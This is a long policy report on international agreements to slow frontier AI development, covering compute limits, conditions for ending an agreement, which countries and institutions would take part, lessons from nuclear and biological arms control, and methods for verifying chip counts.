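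A compute limit that officials adjust using capability tests seems the most practical choice for now. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would test the models that developers were still allowed to train, determine what a given amount of compute could now produce, and revise the limits. The first limit would have to be low enough to leave room for mistakes, because tests could miss an ability and leave the limit too high.

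### How would the limits end?

Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave early. An AI agreement needs such conditions because most of its supporters want development to resume eventually.

The limits could be lifted in steps. Finke distinguishes conditions for relaxing an agreement, for example by raising the compute limit, from conditions for ending it. A good condition should reflect the real danger, be easy to verify, leave governments some control and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke treats reflecting the real danger as the most important of these criteria and having worked in earlier treaties as the least. No condition does well on all four.

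A fixed end date is the easiest to verify. But the danger might be just as great when the date arrives, and companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race. Lobbyists would also know when to press governments to renew or abandon the agreement.

A council of experts could instead decide when it was safe to continue. It might, for example, estimate how likely AI would be to cause human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments might not accept the council's decision, since they could be more or less cautious than the council or care more about unemployment. Alternatively, the council could have a narrower task, such as confirming that researchers had solved a published list of safety problems, which might include proving mathematically that an AI system meets its safety requirements. Progress on such a list would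 be easier to check, but companies would have a strong incentive to meet the wording of the list without making AI much safer.

MIRI's draft agreement would last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have years of proven success, experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls against misuse. They would also want development to resume through a project that the whole world could monitor. These conditions closely match the danger, but governments could argue for years about whether the conditions had been met.

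Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organization works out the conditions for safe development. This would let governments sign before they had settled the hardest question. They would still need to decide in advance whether the limits on development lapse or continue if the organization cannot agree. A government that wanted to resume development could refuse to agree if the limits would then lapse, and one that wanted to keep the limits could do the same if they would continue.

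Governments will probably insist on a right to leave in an emergency. Finke suggests four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. This is mainly meant to let members withdraw in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement started building one. MIRI's draft requires 12 months, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This is meant to keep members from leaving in order to race. A powerful country might refuse to give up its chips, so the longer notice may protect the others only if they can enforce it.

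### What would a pause cost?

Supporters of Plan A worry that chips would pile up during a pause. They call these chips "dry tinder" because developers could use them all at once when the limits ended, making progress explosive. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by someone who worked on the scenario, says a simple slowdown is probably still better than none. But its author expects a bigger improvement from managing the slowdown well, and gives a ten-year Plan A a 95 percent chance of leading to a great future. This estimate reflects one person's confidence in their own plan and assumes that governments carry it out well.

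To make a sudden jump less likely, governments could limit chip production, as MIRI's draft allows, or raise the compute limit gradually at the end of the agreement. Limiting production would also leave less compute for ordinary customers. A gradual restart would work only if the agreement ended in an orderly way, because the chips would already be there if it collapsed.

A pause would also delay whatever benefits stronger AI might bring, such as new medicines and faster economic growth. Kokotajlo told Semafor that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he described Plan A as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions that would still let the economy grow very fast. IFP's plan to redirect chips to existing AI has the same aim. This answers the concern about lost benefits well for a short or narrow limit, but less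 convincingly for MIRI's halt, which could last decades. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up some beneficial abilities. Specialized AI could still help discover drugs, but researchers would lack any stronger general model that might have done it better.

The remaining worry is that an agreement would give governments too much power. They would know where nearly all the large chip clusters were, approve training runs and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse this, and suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeyed it and leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. Anyone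 who thinks it is far off or impossible would see too little benefit to justify the new government powers, and would have good reason to prefer IFP's preparations to a treaty.

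## Which countries would have to join, and who would run it?

How many countries would have to join a slowdown depends on how long it has to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but the rest of the world was left unrestrained, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The United States and China could therefore hold back frontier development for a year or so by themselves. A ten-year halt would also have to cover every other country that could train a frontier model in that time.

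### Who controls the chips and the models?

Some countries matter because frontier developers work there, and others because they make essential parts or host large data centers.

| Place | What it controls | What an agreement would need from it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most leading developers, AI chip design and compute | Limits on its companies, including their data centers abroad |
| China | The closest rival developers and a chip industry of its own | The same limits, and access to its chip factories |
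| Taiwan | Fabrication of most advanced AI chips | Records of every chip and its buyer |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Records of memory sales |
| Netherlands | The only extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Controls on exports and servicing |
| Gulf states | Large data centers, and the money and energy to build more | Inspections, and no secret resale of chips |
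| Other countries | Smaller developers, data centers and skilled researchers | Declaration of large chip clusters |

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), governments could track new AI chips much more easily than those already sold, because so few companies make the chips and their essential parts. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would therefore have to cooperate early, although none of them is home to a leading frontier developer.

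Taiwan would be difficult to include because it is not a member of the United Nations and Beijing claims it as part of China, so the two could hardly sign a treaty as equal states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a precedent for working around this. It inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that involves the United States, although it does not recognize Taiwan's government. Negotiators might do something similar for chip factories, but Taipei would have strong reasons to keep Chinese inspectors out of its most valuable industry.

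Many other countries matter because of the chips they could buy. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million, which dozens of governments could afford. Running efficiently, those chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in about four months, roughly a tenth of a frontier training run today. If algorithms kept getting three times more efficient each year, the same run would match today's frontier a little over two years from now.

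Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force could deal with a few uncooperative states, as long as they did not have too many untracked chips. The absolute number of those chips matters more than their share of the world total. An agreement could cover 99 percent of compute and still fail if the remaining 1 percent were enough for a large training run. Holdouts could also take in researchers, and inspectors would not be able to interview them there.

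The United States and China could begin without everyone else, because they have the main developers and Washington has influence over most of the chip suppliers. Other countries would then have to accept the rules or face suppliers that refused to sell them large numbers of chips without inspections. Chips those countries already owned would remain a problem.

### Three ways to bring countries in

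In MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could later admit other states with significant power or particular influence over AI development, but it would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join the agreement. They propose offering these states security and access to AI infrastructure, and threatening sanctions if that is not enough.

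An agreement between the United States and China is the quickest way to cover the main developers, provided both governments want it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank finds this hopeful, since Chinese cooperation would remove his objection, but admits that such cooperation might not change American policy.

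The Center also wants Washington to coordinate with its allies before seriously considering any joint measures with Beijing. This makes practical sense because the Dutch and South Korean governments would have to enforce many of the rules, and their companies would lose sales under terms that two larger countries had negotiated.

*A coalition of allies that China may join.* Amodei's coalition of democracies could start without China's consent and would include most of the world's compute and chip suppliers. But the holdout would be China, which is only months behind in AI.

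China might not see such a coalition as open to it. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that Amodei's plan ties technical standards to ideology and serves American strategy. According to the Center for American Progress, many observers took a post by the state broadcaster CCTV as a statement of Beijing's conditions for talks: the United States should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and it should first show that any rules work equally well against its own companies.

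A coalition that put binding limits and outside audits on American companies would largely meet CCTV's second demand. But it would not meet the first if it kept denying China chips regardless of how China behaved. Members could make the invitation more believable by publishing the entry terms in advance, including which export controls they would lift for a country that accepted the same inspections. Lifting those controls would mean giving up some of the lead that Amodei wants the coalition to protect.

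*A universal treaty under the United Nations* would have the best claim to represent everyone AI affects. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But nearly 200 governments would have to negotiate the treaty, and Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. A single country could also block the treaty if its ratification were required. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests never entered into force because it required ratification by 44 named states and some refused.

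Negotiators would also have to settle the voting rules. Requiring a larger majority makes decisions harder to reach but leaves fewer states outvoted, according to a passage quoted in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. With one vote per country, governments that own almost no AI chips could outvote both the United States and China. Allocating votes by compute would give the United States about nine times as many as China, which Beijing would not accept. Forethought also lists concurrent majorities, where a decision needs a majority in each of several blocs. One bloc could be the countries with most of the chips and another everyone else, so that neither could overrule the other.

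| Design | Speed | Coverage at the start | Legitimacy | Main holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement opened to others | Fast once the two agree | The main developers | Weak among countries left out | The next developer, in a couple of years |
| Allied coalition | Could start soonest | Most compute and chip suppliers | Strong among members, weak in Beijing | China, within months |
| UN treaty | Slowest | Potentially almost every state | Strongest | Any state whose ratification it requires |

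To last more than a year or two, an agreement would probably need to include at least the United States, China and the main chip suppliers. A UN treaty could come later and give other countries a say, but waiting for one would use up the period when chips are easiest to track.

### What kind of institution could run it?

An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could run the agreement. The IAEA checks what countries declare about their nuclear material, sends inspectors, and reports violations to the UN Security Council. It also helps countries use nuclear technology for medicine and energy. An AI inspectorate would check declared chips and training runs, and could help countries with permitted uses of AI.

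The comparison fails in several ways. Unlike uranium, model weights can be copied, and Barnett notes that those of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it afterwards. An inspectorate could never confirm that a country had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, so it would have to prevent the model from being trained.

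The IAEA also does most of its inspecting in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to start with the two strongest countries in AI, the United States and China. If it found a violation by either of them, it could not rely on the Security Council to act, because both have a veto.

Governments could set up a joint AI research project modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. European countries founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost of equipment that few of them could afford alone. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, praises it as an example of countries choosing shared scientific infrastructure over competition. Governments could limit the AI project to safety research, or make it the only place where anyone may build frontier models.

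The modest form fits the CERN analogy well, because CERN publishes its results and safety methods are more useful when everyone has them. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might gain from publishing safety research even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers could use it to make their open models safer. A single frontier project would need to be much more secretive than CERN and would require a ban on competitors, who have far more to gain commercially and militarily than physicists do. Pooling the work would not solve alignment, and Scher and colleagues doubt that an international body would know how to align advanced AI any better than companies do.

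One option is a club whose members get chips or the use of strong models in return for accepting limits and inspections. This would give countries more reason to join than an inspectorate, which mostly imposes obligations. However, selling chips to members creates more sites to inspect, and a member that leaves keeps the chips it bought. Renting out computing power in monitored data centers would preserve more leverage, because the owner could end the service.

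Members would also have to trust the supplier. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fudan University, the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not easily separate users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Center for American Progress says the models were off the market for weeks. A country that had accepted limits in exchange for those models would have lost access to them even if it had kept to the limits.

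Washington may also ease chip restrictions in return for favors unrelated to AI safety. A headline listed alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the United States had relaxed them for the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict. Chinese open models weaken a club's leverage further because anyone can download them without joining.

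### What exists in late 2026?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Its preliminary report appeared on July 1. The Panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Panel could help governments agree on when a limit is necessary, but its mandate is scientific and gives it no authority to impose one.

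The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every government an equal seat. Governments, companies, academics and civil society attended its first meeting, in Geneva on July 6 and 7. It is a forum for discussion, and nothing said there binds companies. More than 500 of the roughly 1,500 written submissions asked for the process to continue.

China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on July 16 (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by November, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it on November 18,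 according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

WAICO lacks most of the countries in the supply-chain table. According to *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026), its founding members did not include the United States, Japan, South Korea or any EU member. India was also absent, and only ten of Africa's 55 states had joined. Hárs thinks China probably founded its own organization because governments' views on AI differ too much for a UN-level one to appear soon.

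The World AI Cooperation Organization's tasks also have little to do with slowing AI development. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) lists exchanges of technology, coordination of national strategies, joint research and education, and the use of AI in industry and medicine. None of these would let the organization inspect a data center or stop a training run. The Business Times' *Waico* (2026) argues that even without formal authority, it could still shape how the world uses AI. If it sets the technical standards its members adopt, a later agreement may have to work with those standards.

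The existing body closest to the technical work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national institutes that test AI models. Finlay wants the network to work with the UN Panel on what to measure and how. That could help produce tests that several governments trust. But China was not a founding member, and an institute can make a company hand over a model only if its country's laws allow it.

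### What would smaller states gain or lose?

Most countries have no frontier developer, so a limit on training would do them little direct harm. They would gain some protection from accidents they could not have prevented. Their main loss would be the chance to build competitive models later, since an agreement that froze development would keep the United States and China ahead for as long as it lasted.

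Many governments have more immediate concerns. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, meaning gaining the skills, computing and institutions to use AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. China has responded to this demand more directly than advocates of a slowdown. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars, as well as cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

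An agreement could compete with that offer by sharing benefits, for example through cheap access to existing models or a guaranteed amount of computing for hospitals and universities. Larsen and Dean's plan to shift chips from research to customers would free some of the computing needed. But the countries receiving these benefits could become dependent on them. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that spreading AI through private investment could make poorer countries more reliant on the foreign companies that already dominate it.

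The danger would be greater under a slowdown, because the same few governments could control both the rules and the supply. Smaller states would be safer with contracts that guaranteed service as long as they followed the rules, an independent body to settle disputes, local control over data, and staff who could run and test the models themselves. The Gulf states can press harder for such terms because they can offer energy, money and sites for data centers. A country with none of these can offer little except its signature, which is worth more in a UN treaty than in an agreement two governments have already written.

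## What does past arms control show about inspecting a rival?

Rival governments have rarely inspected each other's weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the inspections themselves are usually the obstacle. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise may also learn how to attack it. The paper calls this the transparency-security trade-off. Fear of cheating alone does not explain the rarity, because a country could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

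### How the trade-off works

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country could arm in secret while another watches it. Let λ (lambda) be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ (tau) the chance that the watcher notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. An attempt costs k, and success is worth G. S is what the two countries save by not arming or fighting, and the watcher can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. Ignoring the small discount for waiting one period, the first country keeps its promise if

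(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is what it can expect to lose by cheating, since the reward ends if the attempt succeeds or is noticed, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of 20 for S, 100 for G and 2 for k, the watcher must notice at least 33 percent of attempts if secret arming has a 10 percent chance of success per period, and at least 88 percent if the chance is 20 percent.

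Openness also has an upper limit, because the inspecting country must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Suppose any inspections that catch more than 60 percent of cheating attempts would reveal that much. The two countries could then agree on inspections that catch between 33 and 60 percent of attempts at the slower form of cheating, but no level of inspection would work against the faster form.

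The range is widest when the restricted item is large, slow to build and easy to tell from civilian goods, and when few other secrets are nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on making it into bombs. Production takes place in a few large plants, but bomb-making can happen quickly at many military bases, so inspectors would have to enter all of them. A limit of a hundred bombs is also easier to check than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb then matters much less.

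### The evidence for it

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States invaded in 2003 partly because it took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also ran his personal security. Almost all the obstruction occurred at sites such as that office and his palaces, where an inspector could have learned how to kill him. His officials discussed this danger in recordings that American forces later captured.

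Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, because a factory making airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, as they had in Germany after 1918, but Britain refused to admit them. Its navy warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and the shortage was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it.

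During the Cold War, satellites made some inspections unnecessary. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear missiles in 1964 but agreed to a similar one in 1972, after satellites became able to count missile silos.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. The evidence for the trade-off is still fairly strong, because in several of these cases officials gave it as their reason in private papers that they did not expect their rivals to read.

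### The INF Treaty: inspecting one factory each

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Many had been on mobile launchers, which could evade satellites by moving at night, so the treaty needed inspectors on the ground.

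In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the two sides agreed on much narrower access. Each could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, for 13 years. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans used a sensor that could tell the two apart as missiles left the factory, without revealing the permitted missile's design.

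Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the Soviet Union could have hidden some violations under these rules. The treaty worked because the inspections made large-scale cheating risky enough. Politics also helped, because Mikhail Gorbachev's government concluded that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence. In a later book, Vaynman argues more generally that uncertainty from changes such as a new leader can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

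The resident inspectors left on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, complains that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the process. The five-year delay fits that complaint, and it also shows that detecting a violation does not settle how to respond.

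### New START: counting warheads without seeing them

The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Satellite images can show silos and bombers, but not how many warheads a missile carries under its nose cone, so the treaty allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors picked a missile at a base, and the hosts opened it with covers over the warheads. The inspectors could then count the covered objects without learning how the warheads were built. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

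Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022, during its war in Ukraine. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to stay within its limits. The United States then had to estimate Russian warhead numbers without inspections or regular data exchanges, and it became less confident in its estimates. The treaty expired in February 2026. Later that year, according to War on the Rocks (2026), the great powers had little interest in new arms control agreements.

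This history is discouraging for an AI agreement, which would also depend on access that either government could withdraw during an unrelated dispute. Any verification methods that work from outside the other country would therefore be especially valuable, because they would still work if inspectors lost access.

### Nuclear safeguards: how much, and how soon?

The IAEA's inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity" of a country's nuclear material rather than trying to account for every gram. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb, and inspectors aim to detect its loss before anyone could turn it into a weapon.

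| Material | Significant quantity | Aim: detect within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The times differ because some materials need more work than others. Someone with separated plutonium could make a bomb within weeks, while low-enriched uranium needs more enrichment first.

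An AI inspectorate could set similar targets for chips. If an agreement banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to find a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s within about four months, before it could finish such a run. A cluster of 1,000 would take more than three years. Inspectors would have to keep revising these targets, because algorithms improve and a given number of chips can train a stronger model every year. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, makes about as large a bomb today as it did in 1980.

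Iraq also exposed a weakness in nuclear safeguards. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it ran a secret bomb program while the IAEA was inspecting the material it had declared. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. An AI agreement would also require both inspecting what is declared and looking for what is not, since even perfect inspections of declared data centers would not find a hidden one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared computing follows the rules from checking that there is no large amount of undeclared computing.

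### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons program. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many in an officially civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the authorities blamed on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the program only in 1992, after senior scientists had defected and described it.

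The history of the Biological Weapons Convention is a strong warning against relying on promises, but inspections might not have solved the problem. The same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and a small laboratory can do dangerous work. Governments negotiated an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors could take their trade secrets. The trade-off between inspection and secrecy can therefore stop an agreement even when many of the secrets are commercial, as they would be in AI.

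### What have the United States and China done?

The United States and China have never had a treaty that let them inspect each other's nuclear forces. They agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither can check whether the other complies. The AI incident channel they announced in September 2026 also has no verification.

The United States and China have more experience with inspecting commercial records. American law requires regulators to inspect the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges. China blocked those inspections for years, partly because, it said, the auditors' files might contain state secrets. In 2020, Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from the exchanges, and in 2022 the two countries' regulators made a deal. More than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong and reported full access to the files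 they wanted. This is encouraging, but only one side had to open its files, and it faced a large financial penalty if it refused. Under an AI agreement, American companies would have to accept checks on behalf of Beijing as well.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what the two countries could build from past cooperation. Twelve American, Chinese and other researchers wrote it for the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit. The paper starts by turning broad goals into specific claims that someone could check, then discusses three complementary approaches to checking them. Auditing a developer's records would be oversight-based, a cryptographic proof that a company ran a certain program would be proof-based, and a monitoring device wired into a data center would be infrastructure-based.

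Combining the methods matters because each has a weakness. People can lie to an auditor, a valid proof about one set of chips doesn't cover chips the owner never declared, and someone could tamper with a device. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods are not equally mature, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. Their paper is an agreement among researchers, and neither government has adopted it.

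The technical approaches have drawn some interest in China. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data (*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). But Tsinghua CISS, a security center at the same university, expects openness about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities to remain difficult in the near term. Proofs about commercial models may therefore be a more realistic start than inspections of military ones.

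The United States and China could also develop verification tools together before agreeing on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers verification one of the more suitable subjects for joint research, provided that the work does not expose sensitive information. In 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada, to compare ways of estimating the size of an explosion. A treaty limiting such tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in 1974, took effect in 1990.

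### How far do these cases apply to AI?

Like the battleships of the 1920s, AI chips should be feasible to count, because few companies make them and the large data centers that house them take many months to build and are hard to hide. But like the aircraft of that decade, chips have more than one use. The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a banned model, and the data center looks the same from outside either way. A limit on the number of chips might need little access for inspectors, whereas a limit on what people do with them would need much more.

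*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the difficulty states face in limiting military competition over dual-use technologies without losing valuable civilian uses. One way around this is to restrict civilian uses too. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made secret mechanized armies much easier to detect but done enormous damage to the economy. Switching off every large group of AI chips would similarly make violations easier to detect, with similar harm to the economy.

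An inspector who copied an AI model's weights would have the model itself, whereas an INF inspector who learned something about a missile's design still could not take the missile. A careless inspection of a model could therefore give a rival the capability that the agreement was meant to restrict. If the inspectorate kept a copy of the weights, thieves could also steal it.

Private companies own most frontier data centers, which may make inspections easier for states to accept. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian companies to threaten a state less than inspections of military bases. But the companies have a lot to lose, and their lawyers and investors may resist even if their governments agree. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, warns that such legal and commercial obstacles may stop an agreement before any technical limit does.

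The conditions that ease the trade-off are only partly present. Satellites can help find data centers. A neutral inspectorate could limit its reports to whether a country had complied, but both sides would have to trust it. Iraq had good reason to distrust the UN's inspectors once the CIA had infiltrated them. Open societies are also easier to watch, and the United States publishes much more about its companies than China does, so Washington would probably ask for more inspections and Beijing would have more to hide from them.

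### What must inspectors see?

The INF sensor and the New START covers each let inspectors check one fact while concealing nearly everything else. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo proposes the same principle for AI, which it calls structured transparency. The parties would agree on a short list of claims that outsiders can check and keep the rest secret. Amodo is an engineering company that builds verification equipment, so it has a stake in the idea, but the principle fits the nuclear record well.

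| What an inspector must be able to confirm | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Where the large groups of chips are, and how many there are | Chip designs and prices |
| Declared work uses nearly all the chips' capacity | What customers asked and what the model answered |
| A training run stayed below the limit | Weights, training data and code |
| The model in use is the one that passed an agreed test | The weights and the test questions |
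| No large group of chips is missing from the declaration | How intelligence agencies searched for it |

Methods for confirming the second, third and fourth rows without seeing the secrets are at an early stage. Baker and colleagues think every technical difficulty they found has a plausible solution, but they expect that cheaters could get around the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress. They also warn that verification without adequate limits could leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

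Some of the information inspectors need is sensitive however carefully they handle it. A complete register of data centers is also a list of targets, and a country's total compute is a good guide to its strength. Inspectors could report that a country was below a limit without saying by how much, but they would still have to know where the chips were.

Military computing is the hardest part to include in an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice, arguing that inspecting the bases could have given the United States targets for an attack. Washington and Beijing would probably demand a similar exemption for military data centers. They would then need to limit the size of those centers, and each would need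 to be able to check the other's compliance from outside. Otherwise, either country could move a banned training run into a military data center.

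## How could inspectors find and count AI chips?

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of an AI agreement into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that

- a company really did the training or other work it declared
- that work had the properties the rules require
- the declared work accounts for nearly all the use of known data centers
- nobody has hidden data centers, or large numbers of scattered chips, that could do forbidden work

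A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. The fourth check is finding and counting chips, which is harder the fewer hidden chips a cheater needs.

### How many hidden chips would be enough?

If a training run uses 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, one chip performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year (10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds). Dividing the size of a banned run by that figure gives the number of hidden chips needed to finish it in a year.

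| Size of banned run | Hidden H100s needed | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.1 MW | $2.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 1 MW | $24 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 10 MW | $240 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 100 MW | $2.4 billion |

The prices assume $30,000 a chip. The power figures follow from an estimate by Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts (MW). A cheater who could wait two years would need half as many chips.

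In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues assume a faster rate of 10^15 FLOP of useful work per chip per second. At that rate, about 320 hidden chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, and 32 could reach 10^24.

A frontier training run today takes about 10^27 FLOP, so anyone secretly trying to match it would have to hide a very large facility. Breaking MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take only about ten servers, which could fit in a back room. A lower limit is therefore much harder to enforce, and governments would have to keep lowering any limit as algorithms improved.

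### How many chips are there, and where?

*How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates by Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch's analysts used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the buildings that house about 3 million of them, or 15 percent. They looked only for large sites, so governments with inspectors and intelligence agencies should be able to find more.

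It is easier to identify who owns the chips than which buildings they are in. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips, 78 percent of the total, to the companies that own them, and a government could order those companies to declare where the chips are. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

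Many of those chips probably belong to universities and small firms that would register them if the law required it. But 800 H100s are enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year, and they make up only 0.004 percent of the world's stock, so inspectors would have to account for almost all of the unknown chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is 125 times the number needed for such a run, and the buyers have good reason not to register their chips.

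### Why track chips instead of searching for buildings?

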